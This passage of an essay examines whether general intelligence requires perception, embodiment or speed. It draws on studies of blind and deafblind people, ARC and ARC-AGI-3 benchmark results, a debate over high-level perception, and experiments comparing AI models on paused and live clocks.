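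Language models don't quite confirm the hypothesis. Although they run on computers, which are symbol systems, they work by adjusting and combining huge numbers of numerical weights rather than by applying explicit rules to symbols, as Newell and Simon's programs did. They still support the broader idea that a machine can do a great deal of reasoning without a body.

### People born blind or deafblind

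People who lack one or more senses provide evidence about what human reasoning needs. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one, became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge in 1711, and lectured on optics. His case alone shows that someone can become an excellent mathematician with almost no visual experience.

Blind people also learn a good deal about vision from language. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied Kelli, a girl blind since soon after birth, who had worked out that looking means exploring with one's main sense. When they asked her to "look up", she raised her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads. When they told her she could touch something but not look at it, she tapped it, and when they told her to look, she explored it with her hands.

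In 2021 Judy Kim and colleagues reported a similar result for colour. Adults born blind agreed less than sighted people about the colours of particular things, but both groups reasoned similarly about why things have the colours they do. For example, both thought two natural objects of the same kind were more likely to be the same colour than two manufactured objects of the same kind.

Mathematics seems to use similar parts of the brain in blind and sighted people. Shipra Kanjlia and colleagues found in 2016 that a region near the top of the brain responded to equations in people born blind, as it does in sighted people. In the blind group, parts of the visual cortex responded too.

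Turing thought that a machine's lack of eyes and legs need not matter much, and cited Helen Keller. She lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language from words her teacher spelled into her hand, and graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904. Turing took her case to show that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. Research on deaf children supports him. Tyron Woolfe and colleagues found in 2002 that deaf children who had signed with their deaf parents from birth were better at working out what other people believe than those who learned to sign late. Since both groups were deaf, the difference probably came from early conversation.

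Keller had 19 months of sight and hearing, though, and she never lost touch, smell or the ability to explore. Deafblindness from birth is rare and often comes with other disabilities, so it is hard to isolate the effects of missing two senses. There is also some evidence about limited movement. In 2002 Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and adolescents with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles, sometimes so early that a child never walks. On average they scored no lower on reasoning than their siblings or healthy children.

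These studies refute any theory on which abstract reasoning needs sight, hearing or normal movement in particular. Sminchisescu's view is compatible with them, because he says that higher cognition requires only a sufficiently rich connection to the world, not any one sense. Nobody has observed a person who grew up with no senses at all. Without any means of communication, such a person could not have learned a language or shown anyone that they could reason.

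### Machines that learned from text

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in which Chen, Belkin and two other academics argued that AI already shows general intelligence. They weighed increasingly demanding kinds of evidence, as we do when we judge people. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of this evidence. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second olympiad medals and doctoral-level work in several fields, and the third revolutionary discoveries that few people ever make. Chen and colleagues credited language models with the first two, and considered many familiar features of human thought unnecessary for general intelligence.

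For conversation, Chen and colleagues cite an imitation game in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who ran the experiment, had instructed the model to play a particular character. Without that instruction, the figure was 36%. Each conversation lasted only five minutes, so the result is better evidence of how well a model can pass as a person than of the range of problems it can solve.

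The philosopher Edward Feser, quoted in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, objects that the comment never seriously defines intelligence and amounts to another appeal to the Turing test, which can't distinguish intelligence from clever simulation. This is a good objection if "intelligence" means an inner process or understanding. It is weaker if the word means an ability to learn and solve problems, because a simulated solution to an equation is still a solution. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the comment's more careful claim that AI is generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", which means AI could still fail other reasonable standards.

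The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are better evidence than any conversation. The Riemann hypothesis had gone unproved for over 160 years, so Claude can't have found the proof in a book. The models that produced such results had trained on images as well as text, but mostly on text, and photographs contain little that could help with a conjecture about prime numbers. The models also had no bodies and had never crawled or grasped anything. A system can therefore acquire whatever abilities the proofs required without having moved around in the world, and use them without real-time perception.

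An obvious objection is that people with senses wrote the text that models train on. Harnad calls the indirect grounding of words "parasitic" on direct sensorimotor grounding. A geometry textbook records what its author learned partly by drawing and looking at figures, and a model trained on it may benefit from that experience. A blind person who learns about colour from conversation similarly relies on what others have seen. The proofs show that abstract reasoning can operate without perception, but not that it could have originated in a world where nothing had ever perceived.

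But the rejoinder concedes that the models do not need senses of their own, though they may need facts and concepts that somebody once acquired through the senses. Similarly, a navigator can plan a route from a map without having visited the country, though a surveyor had to go there to make the map. Moravec, Brooks and LeCun were making recommendations to engineers, who have much less reason to make a machine acquire this knowledge through its own senses if they can give it what people have already recorded.

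Some systems have learned without any human text. AlphaGo Zero began with only the rules of Go and random moves, and became superhuman by playing against itself. In 2024 Shiyang Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on patterns of cells switching on and off in rows, produced by simple mathematical rules. Models trained on the more complex patterns later learned reasoning puzzles and chess moves better. People chose the game and the rules behind the patterns, and neither system was general. Still, both learned something abstract from material that didn't describe the physical world, so not all reasoning has to grow out of perception. Whether *general* reasoning could grow from such material alone is unknown.

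### Three test cases

Most real minds combine reasoning, perception and speed to some degree. Imagining a mind in which one of them is missing or extreme makes it easier to see what a definition of general intelligence requires.

Suppose a woman thinks normally but can receive only one letter each year and send only one back. Asking her "Is 91 prime?" would take nine years, leaving out the spaces, and her "no" would take another two. A letter carries at most log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, so in 80 years she could send at most about 376 bits. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits per second, an ordinary person produces that much in about 38 seconds.

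Most of us would still call her generally intelligent, since the fault is in her connection to the world. The journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby was in a much milder version of her position after a stroke left him almost completely paralysed. He dictated a book by blinking one eye, and his readers didn't conclude that he had become less intelligent. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain "given sufficient time and information". The woman meets this definition, though she would die before she could prove it. A definition based on measured results would exclude her, because it treats a lack of opportunity to show ability as a lack of ability.

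It matters how she got into this state. If she had an ordinary childhood and then lost contact, her case is an example of reasoning that no longer needs perception. If the connection had always been this slow, she would have received about five letters by her fifth birthday and could not have learned a language, and it is hard to see how she could "think normally".

Suppose a man's whole mind, including his perception, ran a thousand times slower than usual. A four-way choice that takes other people 0.6 seconds would take him ten minutes, and an hour's work on a proof would take nearly six weeks. In 80 years he would do about 29 days' worth of thinking.

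A day would seem to him to last about a minute and a half. He would never see someone cross a room, but he could watch a bean plant climb its pole and might be able to steer it. He can still perceive events in real time, but only slower ones. If the rest of the world slowed down by the same factor, nobody could detect any difference. His handicap is therefore a mismatch between his speed and that of his surroundings, and examining his mind alone would not reveal it.

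Universal intelligence gives this man the same score as his normal self, because it counts turns rather than elapsed time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's timed test gives him zero. If each action takes him 1,000 seconds, an hour-long test would end before reaching a time slot long enough for him to complete one. An employer would get a thousandth of the usual work from him.

A hunting dragonfly takes off from its perch, flies to where a passing insect is about to be, and catches it, often in less than half a second. In some studies it succeeds more than nine times in ten. In 2015 Matteo Mischiati and colleagues showed that the dragonfly turns its head to compensate for the prey's expected movement and for its own, which suggests that its brain predicts both.

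The dragonfly's hunting shows superb real-time perception and even includes a simple world model in LeCun's sense. But the dragonfly isn't generally intelligent under any of the definitions, because it can do little else. Its hunting skill counts for little on Chollet's measure because most of it is inborn.

| Definition | One letter a year | Slowed a thousandfold | Dragonfly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Yes, if she lives long enough to take enough turns | Yes, the same as an ordinary person | No, too narrow |
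| Timed anytime test (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe) | No | No, in a test of ordinary length | No |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | Yes, if she needs few letters to learn | Yes, time is free | No |
| Adaptation under scarcity (Wang) | Her thinking qualifies, but almost every deadline passes before she can reply | Yes, though only slow deadlines are within reach | Only to the small extent that it adapts |
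| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Not on any results she could produce | Yes, if the tasks have no time limits | No |
| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Close to zero on the tests | At most about 83%, without the points that depend on speed | Close to zero |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | No | No | No |

The definitions differ on whether the two slow thinkers have general intelligence, but all of them exclude the dragonfly, so speed is at most one requirement among several. The dragonfly is also a problem for the last step of the evolutionary argument, that reasoning follows fairly easily once perception and action are in place. Dragonflies and their close relatives have been catching insects in mid-air for about 300 million years, and none has developed the kind of abstract reasoning that algebra requires.

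## Experiments that separate seeing from reasoning in AI models

Researchers can partly separate seeing from reasoning in an AI model by giving it the same puzzle as an image, a written description or rows of numbers. If its score depends on the format, something other than the difficulty of the puzzle's rule must be causing the difference. This separation is harder to achieve in people, because researchers can't switch off a person's senses to measure the reasoning that remains.

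### The same puzzle as a picture and as numbers

Many of these experiments use puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet introduced alongside his definition of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a small puzzle of this kind, in which solid squares are green and shaded squares are blue:

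```
Example 1                 Example 2                 Test
before       after        before       after        before
· ████· ·    · · · · ·    · · · · ▒▒   · · · · ▒▒   ▒▒· · · ·
· ██· · ·    · · · · ·    · ██· · ▒▒   · · ██· ▒▒   ▒▒· · · ·
· · · · ·    · ████· ·    · ████· ▒▒   · · ████▒▒   ▒▒· · · ██
· · · · ·    · ██· · ·    · · · · ▒▒   · · · · ▒▒   ▒▒· · ████
▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒   ▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒   · · · · ▒▒   · · · · ▒▒   ▒▒· · · ·
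```

Most people soon see that the green shape slides until it hits the blue wall, so in the test it should move two squares to the left. Here is the same puzzle with 0 for an empty square, 1 for blue and 3 for green:

```
Example 1 before: [[0,3,3,0,0],[0,3,0,0,0],[0,0,0,0,0],[0,0,0,0,0],[1,1,1,1,1]]
Example 1 after:  [[0,0,0,0,0],[0,0,0,0,0],[0,3,3,0,0],[0,3,0,0,0],[1,1,1,1,1]]
Example 2 before: [[0,0,0,0,1],[0,3,0,0,1],[0,3,3,0,1],[0,0,0,0,1],[0,0,0,0,1]]
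Example 2 after:  [[0,0,0,0,1],[0,0,3,0,1],[0,0,3,3,1],[0,0,0,0,1],[0,0,0,0,1]]
Test before:      [[1,0,0,0,0],[1,0,0,0,0],[1,0,0,0,3],[1,0,0,3,3],[1,0,0,0,0]]
Answer:           [[1,0,0,0,0],[1,0,0,0,0],[1,0,3,0,0],[1,3,3,0,0],[1,0,0,0,0]]
```

The rule is the same, but the shape and the wall no longer stand out. Two squares that touch vertically in the picture are five numbers apart in the list, and 30 apart in the largest ARC grids, which measure 30 by 30.

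People do very well with the pictures. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the original set, ARC-AGI-1. At least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle in its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that ARC puzzles suit human eyesight and that AI models failed them mostly because they couldn't see what was in the pictures. The models had found these puzzles hard for years, and many researchers had concluded that they were bad at reasoning. Wang, Huang and colleagues didn't measure how much worse people do when the puzzles are presented as numbers, though it would be surprising if the difference were small.

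### Describing first and reasoning second

Wang and colleagues tested their idea by splitting the work into two stages. In the first, a vision-language model receives one image at a time and describes it in words, with instructions to note things people would notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. It never sees two images together, so it can't compare "before" with "after" and include the rule in its description. In the second stage, a model receives all the puzzle's images along with the descriptions and works out the answer.

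The experiments used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids. In one puzzle, the solver has to turn a green shape, and how far depends on the position of a yellow square inside a small block in the corner. In Bongard-LOGO, one group of line drawings shares a concept that a second group lacks, and the solver decides which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, some combinations of objects make a board light up, and the solver predicts what a new combination will do.

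| Puzzles | Model | Images only | Images and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

The gains are similar in percentage points, but the gain on Mini-ARC is proportionally larger. GPT-4o solved two and a half times as many Mini-ARC puzzles with descriptions as without. On Bongard-LOGO, where guessing gets half the answers right, its lead over chance nearly doubled, from 12 percentage points to 23.

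The most informative result came from combining two models. GPT-4o scored 93% on ACRE from the images alone, and LLaVA-1.5 scored much lower. When GPT-4o described the images and LLaVA-1.5 reasoned from the descriptions, the score was 82.5%, 48 points higher than when LLaVA-1.5 did both steps. GPT-4o's descriptions closed about 85% of the gap between the two models' scores from the images alone.

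Wang and colleagues attribute the gains entirely to better perception, arguing that describing images separately doesn't make the rule easier to find. This claim is slightly overstated for the experiments in which the same model described the images and looked for the rule. Writing descriptions also gives a model more steps of computation and prompts it to consider each image carefully. A control in which the model wrote an equal amount of text about something else would have shown how much this mattered. The objection applies less to the mixed experiment, because LLaVA-1.5 received written descriptions in both conditions and only their quality differed.

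### Where the errors came from

Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning to find out where each failed attempt went wrong. They divided the task into four steps: seeing the examples, inferring the rule, seeing the test image and applying the rule to it. They assigned each failure to the earliest step with a mistake. The table combines the two kinds of perceptual error into one total and the two kinds of reasoning error into another.

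| Sample | Perception errors, images only | Reasoning errors, images only | Perception errors, with descriptions | Reasoning errors, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, 50 puzzles | 39 | 5 | 24 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, 100 puzzles | 32 | 6 | 13 | 14 |
| ACRE, 50 puzzles | 32 | 6 | 25 | 7 |
| Total | 103 | 17 | 62 | 34 |

With images alone, 103 of the 120 failures (86%) began with a perceptual mistake. Perfect perception would not necessarily have prevented all 103, because when a model misreads an example, any weakness in its ability to infer the rule stays hidden. Descriptions removed 41 perceptual errors but exposed some of these weaknesses. Reasoning errors rose from 17 to 34, so total failures fell by only 24.

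When GPT-4o described the ACRE images, the sample no longer contained any perceptual errors. In all nine remaining failures, LLaVA-1.5 made a mistake in working out the rule. Perception was therefore the first obstacle for these models, but often not the only one.

LLaVA-1.5 (2023) and GPT-4o (2024) are now very old by the standards of the field, so the percentages describe an earlier stage of AI. The method is still useful because anyone can repeat it with a newer model.

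### Text against images

These results are also hard to use to explain the official ARC scores, because ARC Prize gives models lists of numbers. Under its testing policy, it accepts models that can't process images at all. Wang and colleagues assume that developers mostly test leading models on ARC with pictures, but misread pictures can't have caused the low official scores. A model might also have trouble recovering a two-dimensional shape from a list, however.

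In 2023 Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, and two colleagues tested GPT-4 on very simple ARC-style puzzles. It solved about two-thirds of them as text, while the version that accepted images solved about a quarter of them as images. People solved nearly all of them.

Two years later, Mitchell's group, led by Claas Beger, tested newer reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles built around simple ideas such as "inside" and "above". OpenAI's o3 solved about three-quarters of the puzzles as text, roughly the same as people. It solved fewer than a third from images, even when it could write Python code to process them.

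Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state the rule they had used, and checked whether it was the one the puzzle's designer intended. Suppose a puzzle asks the solver to keep the highest shape in each grid, and in every example that shape also has the lowest colour number. Someone who keeps the shape with the lowest colour number will get the examples right without understanding "highest". The models took shortcuts like this much more often than people did, so their scores on text overstated how well they grasped the concepts.

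With images, by contrast, scoring only the final answer underestimated the models' reasoning, because they often stated the intended rule but then failed to produce the right grid. Beger and colleagues' results therefore support Wang and colleagues' claim that poor vision can hide good reasoning, but they also show that taking vision out of a test doesn't guarantee that it measures the reasoning its designers intended.

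In a November 2025 paper called *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Keya Hu and colleagues drew a more practical conclusion: if people solve the puzzles partly by seeing, a machine could too. They placed each grid on a larger canvas and trained a small image-processing network to turn the "before" picture into the "after" picture. During training they moved and resized the grids, so the network had to learn that a shape is the same wherever it appears. For each new puzzle, they trained the network a little further on that puzzle's examples before asking for an answer.

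The network used no language and had only about 18 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading language model. A combination of several such networks solved 60.4% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, close to the average person's score. Systems can therefore solve the same puzzles by treating them as pictures or as text, so we can't tell from a high ARC score alone which kind of processing produced it.

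Models have also become better at using images since Wang and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol finished the video game Pokémon FireRed with a setup that gave it only images. GPT-6 Astra passed 75 of Aggarwal and Welleck's 100 games from screenshots when the games paused for it, so it must have read most of the screens well enough to play. Neither result compares an image with a text version of the same task, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have learned from the large amount of Pokémon advice online. But we can no longer assume that a leading model fails at a visual puzzle because it can't make out the objects.

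The format can still matter for smaller models. ARC Prize gave Tufa Labs first place in a competition round that closed at the end of June 2026. The team's system used an open model with 27 billion parameters. For each position, the system chose whether to look at a picture, read the grid as text or call a tool that zoomed in on separate regions. The team attributed its gains to using several formats and to better underlying models, and found that hand-designed tools made the results worse.

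### Games without instructions

The competition used ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static puzzles with 135 small games. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, a handful of keys and sometimes the ability to click on a cell, but no explanation of the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. A player has to experiment, work out what the keys do, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win.

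The designers wanted the difficulty to lie in reasoning and not perception, so they made the games turn-based. The score depends on the number of actions, compared with a typical successful person's:

level score = (person's actions ÷ model's actions)².

A model that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25% on that level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Credit for beating people is capped, and later levels count for more. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model could reason for an hour before each key press without lowering its score. The median human attempt took 7.4 minutes, but people's time doesn't affect the score either.

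People see the games as coloured pictures on a screen. ARC Prize's *Game Schema* specifies that an agent instead receives each frame as structured data, with every cell as an integer from 0 to 15. A full frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells. OpenAI confirms that its models got only this text version in ARC Prize's tests. The models therefore had to play from something like the second form of the sliding puzzle, on a grid with more than 160 times as many cells.

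In the first results, from March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the numerical format of the frames did not cause the low scores. Researchers at Duke University built software that let the same model run code to search and process its record of the game. On one game, its score rose from 0% to 97.1%, even though the frames arrived in the same format as before. On another, its score stayed at 0%.

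This shows that the numbers contained everything a model needed, but it doesn't quite show that models could read them without the help of code. A program can find the connected green cells in a list of numbers more reliably than a language model can, so the models may have relied on code for some of the perception as well as some of the memory.

The replays provide better evidence. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games alongside the models' explanations of their moves. The most common failure began with a correct observation. In one game, Opus 4.7 noticed by its sixth move that one key turned a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the bucket and then dip it to copy the pattern in the corner. GPT-5.5, by contrast, often came up with the right idea among many others, such as Tetris, Frogger and the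 Tower of Hanoi, but didn't commit to it.

These models perceived enough to make progress but failed to combine what they perceived. Wang and colleagues diagnosed the opposite problem in GPT-4o, but the two results don't contradict each other, because the models, the tasks and the form of the input all differed.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9%.

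In ARC Prize's standard setup, which gave the lower figure, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write after each move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the other setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI had already found in July that without the private reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol had to figure out the game afresh on every turn. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and added the summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

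The newer models show the same gap between setups. For the three later models below, the standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the highest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard setup | Highest score ARC Prize lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
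| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Memory explains much of this gap. With the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it. With the setup that preserved its reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort, including the one labelled "none". Keeping its reasoning from earlier moves seems to have mattered more than thinking longer about each move. A test of perception or reasoning may therefore be measuring memory.

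Practice probably also explains some of the improvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained the model on similar games. On Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one familiar kind of puzzle before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way.

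This weakens the case that Opus 5 had become a much better reasoner in general, but not the evidence about perception. A model can't have learned to see or react quickly by practising on games that are presented as numbers and pause until it moves.

### Astra's notes and programs

Astra's notes, which give some idea of how it played, reduce each scene to a kind of algebra. A note such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the turn, the player's position, whether the player is carrying anything, and the direction the player faces. Another lists the lengths of several extending arms, and a third gives the order in which to lengthen and shorten them. Opus 5 had done something similar in July, when it wrote equations for a game about reflections.

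Astra turned the arms into symbols and calculated what would happen, whereas a person playing the same game would look at the arms and picture them moving. Using this method with its reasoning preserved, Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline.

In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. In a maze game with patrolling guards, it began with a program for finding paths. It then added one for combat and one that predicted where the guards would go, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. The human players had no such tools, so these results reflect the combined performance of Astra and its programs.

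Other models have succeeded in much the same way. Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 using Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents. The toolkit stored the grid as text in a file that the model could search with ordinary programming tools. The model never saw a screenshot.

A system can therefore learn the rules of an unfamiliar world, set itself a goal and reach it in fewer steps than most people, without pictures and without having to react in time. In operation, this kind of reasoning doesn't require vision or speed, but it does require perception in the broader sense of forming a usable representation of the present surroundings. Before Astra could write its note about a player facing west, it had to infer from the 4,096 integers that certain cells were a player and that the player had a front.

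### Is the description already part of the answer?

The philosopher David Chalmers and the cognitive scientists Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter centred a 1992 critique of AI on that kind of decision. They called it high-level perception, meaning the use of concepts to make sense of a situation. Their argument is a problem for any experiment in which researchers give a reasoner a description and credit the reasoner with everything that follows.

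They argued that how we represent something depends on what we want to do with it. For example, we may describe DNA as a zipper with two separating halves when explaining how it copies itself, but as a computer program when explaining heredity. Neither description is simply what DNA looks like, and a person who has the right one for the problem has already done much of the thinking. If so, a separate module could not prepare descriptions in advance for a reasoning module, because only the reasoning can determine which description is needed.

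One of their targets was BACON, a program that had rediscovered Kepler's third law. Under this law, the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. BACON found the formula after its programmers had given it a table containing only distances and years, whereas Kepler had to discover that those were the quantities to compare.

Another target of criticism was the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program by Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner that finds analogies by matching relations. It could match the solar system to an atom, with the sun as the nucleus and the planets as electrons. But people had written both descriptions so that they contained corresponding relations.

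Chalmers and colleagues preferred Copycat, a program that Hofstadter and Mitchell designed to build descriptions while searching for an analogy. Suppose that abc changes to abd and we want to change mrrjjj in the same way. The obvious answer is mrrkkk, which replaces the last group with the next letter of the alphabet. But if we describe mrrjjj by the sizes of its groups, it becomes 1-2-3, a sequence like abc, and the answer is mrrjjjj, or 1-2-4. We have no reason to count the letters until we compare the string with abc.

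The objection applies quite well to Wang and colleagues' experiment. Their first stage described each image in isolation, so it couldn't reveal the rule, but it could still choose details that made the rule easier to find. In the sliding puzzle, "a green shape above a blue wall" and "eight coloured squares out of 25" are both accurate, but only the first makes the rule easy to find. The researchers partly made that choice by instructing the model to look for objects and shapes, so the experiment moved some work from the model to them, as well as from reasoning to perception.

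Forbus, Gentner, Arthur Markman and Ronald Ferguson replied in 1998. They agreed that people revise their descriptions as they think, but denied that this makes the two processes inseparable. One process can build a description, another can compare it with something else, and the result of the comparison can lead the first to revise its description. An earlier program, PHINEAS, worked in such a cycle when it explained new physical events by analogy with familiar ones. Copycat did not avoid the problem of prepared descriptions either, because its designers had supplied the letters, their order and the idea of a group.

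They also argued that the same matching process works on stories, physics problems and diagrams, which would be hard to explain if matching depended on how each kind of description is built. In 2017, Andrew Lovett and Forbus gave this reply some practical support by describing a model that used structure-mapping to solve the pattern puzzles of a standard intelligence test, and did better than about three-quarters of American adults. The model worked out most of the relations between the shapes itself, and described them differently if its first attempt failed, but the researchers had redrawn the puzzles for it shape by shape.

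The reply shows that researchers can study reasoning and representation separately, but the warning about credit still applies. When a reasoner does well with somebody else's description, we have to ask how much of the solution the description contained, and the answer will vary between experiments.

This warning applies less to ARC-AGI-3 than to the two-stage experiment, because the models received numbers and had to find the players, walls and arms themselves. They also revised their descriptions when a prediction failed, as both sides of the 1990s debate would have wanted. But unlike a street at night, the world they saw was already divided into neat cells and contained almost nothing irrelevant, so the designers had done some of the work for them.

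But perception, as Chalmers and colleagues use the word, is mostly finding the right concept, which can take years, as it did for Kepler. Their argument gives a good reason to count choosing a representation as part of general intelligence, but it doesn't suggest that the choice must be visual or quick.

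## What happens to strong reasoners when the clock keeps running

An ARC-AGI-3 game waits while the model thinks, so GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score doesn't show how it would do if the games kept going. Comparing that score with its 9% in Aggarwal and Welleck's live games doesn't settle the question, because the two sets of games differ in rules, graphics and controls as well as timing. Researchers get a clearer answer by giving one model the same task several times and changing only the timing.

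### Three clocks for one task

Suppose a model has to buy a concert ticket that stays on sale for eight seconds. It looks at the page, writes 320 tokens of reasoning and clicks the right button, but the click arrives after twelve seconds. This attempt fails on a live clock but succeeds on a paused one. Only the clock differs between the two runs, so the delay must explain the difference.

The model may have written too much before clicking, or the computers running it may have been slow. A token clock helps to tell these apart. Tang and colleagues calculate the delay as

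delay = n ÷ (B × f),

where n is the number of tokens the model writes before it acts, f is the number of screenshots per simulated second, and B is the number of tokens that use up the interval between two screenshots. They set B to 64 and f to 1. With these values, 320 tokens of thought delay the action by 320 ÷ (64 × 1) = 5 seconds, and the model misses the screenshots in between. The ticket is still on sale after five seconds, so slow computers were to blame. If the model had written 640 tokens, the delay would have been ten seconds, and it would have failed on the token clock too.

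| Paused clock | Token clock | Live clock | Likely cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The model can't do the task even with unlimited time |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | The model writes too much before it acts |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | The hardware or connection is slower than the token clock assumes |

The token clock works well for a single model. In Wen and colleagues' experiments with DeepSeek's models, the number of tokens accounted for 99.86% of the variation in running time. Comparisons between models are rougher, because larger models usually take longer per token and different models divide the same text into different tokens. The token clock also leaves out the time a model takes to process a screenshot. It measures how few tokens a model uses to reason, which is only one part of how fast the model responds.

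### Early models failed with or without a pause

In an early version of this comparison, *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) had vision-language models play ten popular games from the 1990s, including the shooter *Doom II* and the platform game *Kirby's Dream Land*. The models received only screenshots and a basic description of the goals and controls. The games kept running while the models thought, so the models' actions were often out of date when they arrived. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed an average of 0.48% of each game. In a variant that paused while the models thought, the best score was 1.6%.

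The average score was 0.48% in the live test and 1.6% in the paused test because the first was averaged over ten games and the second over three. Both scores come from the same checkpoint, 4.8% of the way through *Kirby's Dream Land*. Of the seven models, only GPT-4o reached a checkpoint in a paused game that it had missed in the live version. Zhang and colleagues saw better play between checkpoints when the games paused, but no model got far.

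These models made many mistakes that had little to do with speed. In a *Zelda* game, every model noticed that the exit was at the bottom of the room, then kept pressing "down" wherever its character stood. In a simple exercise in dragging a marker along a path, the best model finished one level out of ten. Pausing a game reveals little about the effect of time pressure when a model can barely play it. A weak model can also gain little from being fast. In *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a small, fast model still failed nearly all the unpaused browser games.

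### Realtime-Bench

By late 2026, when Tang and colleagues published Realtime-Bench, the leading models were far more capable. The benchmark has 50 tasks: 30 on imitation websites and 20 games. One web task is to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600, and one game is to steer a snake to five apples. Delay hurts a model's chances in every task, because seats sell out, auctions close and obstacles keep coming.

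The first experiment tested 12 models on a live clock. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 44% of the tasks in its best run and 36% in all three runs. It took about four seconds per decision, while Jev 1.13, which picks from a list of possible actions instead of writing text, took half a second. Jev could attempt only the web tasks and passed about a fifth of them, while Astra passed about half of them.

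They then compared six of the models on all three clocks. These are the pass rates at low reasoning effort, a setting that makes a model think briefly. The live figures come from the first of three runs.

| Model | Paused clock | Token clock | Live clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 54% | 28% |
| Kimi-K3 | 60% | 24% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 34% | 16% |
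| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 22% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 16% | 22% | 16% |

The last two models are designed for quick responses, for example in spoken conversation. On the live clock, GPT-Realtime-2 did almost as well as Claude Opus 5. When the tasks paused, Claude passed nearly four times as many as it had live, while GPT-Realtime-2 did no better. Claude is a strong reasoner short of time and GPT-Realtime-2 is quick but weak, though they look about equally able from the live scores alone. Each task is worth two points, so differences of a few points mean little, and GPT-Realtime-2's higher score on the token clock than on the paused clock is probably chance.

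At high reasoning effort, the running clock lowered pass rates even more. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each passed 70% of the tasks on the paused clock, but only 14% and 24% on the live clock. On the token clock they passed 30% and 34%. Claude therefore lost 56 points between the paused and live clocks, but 40 between the paused and token clocks. Gemini lost 46 and 36. If 64 tokens per second is a fair speed, most of the loss came from how much these models wrote rather than from slow servers.

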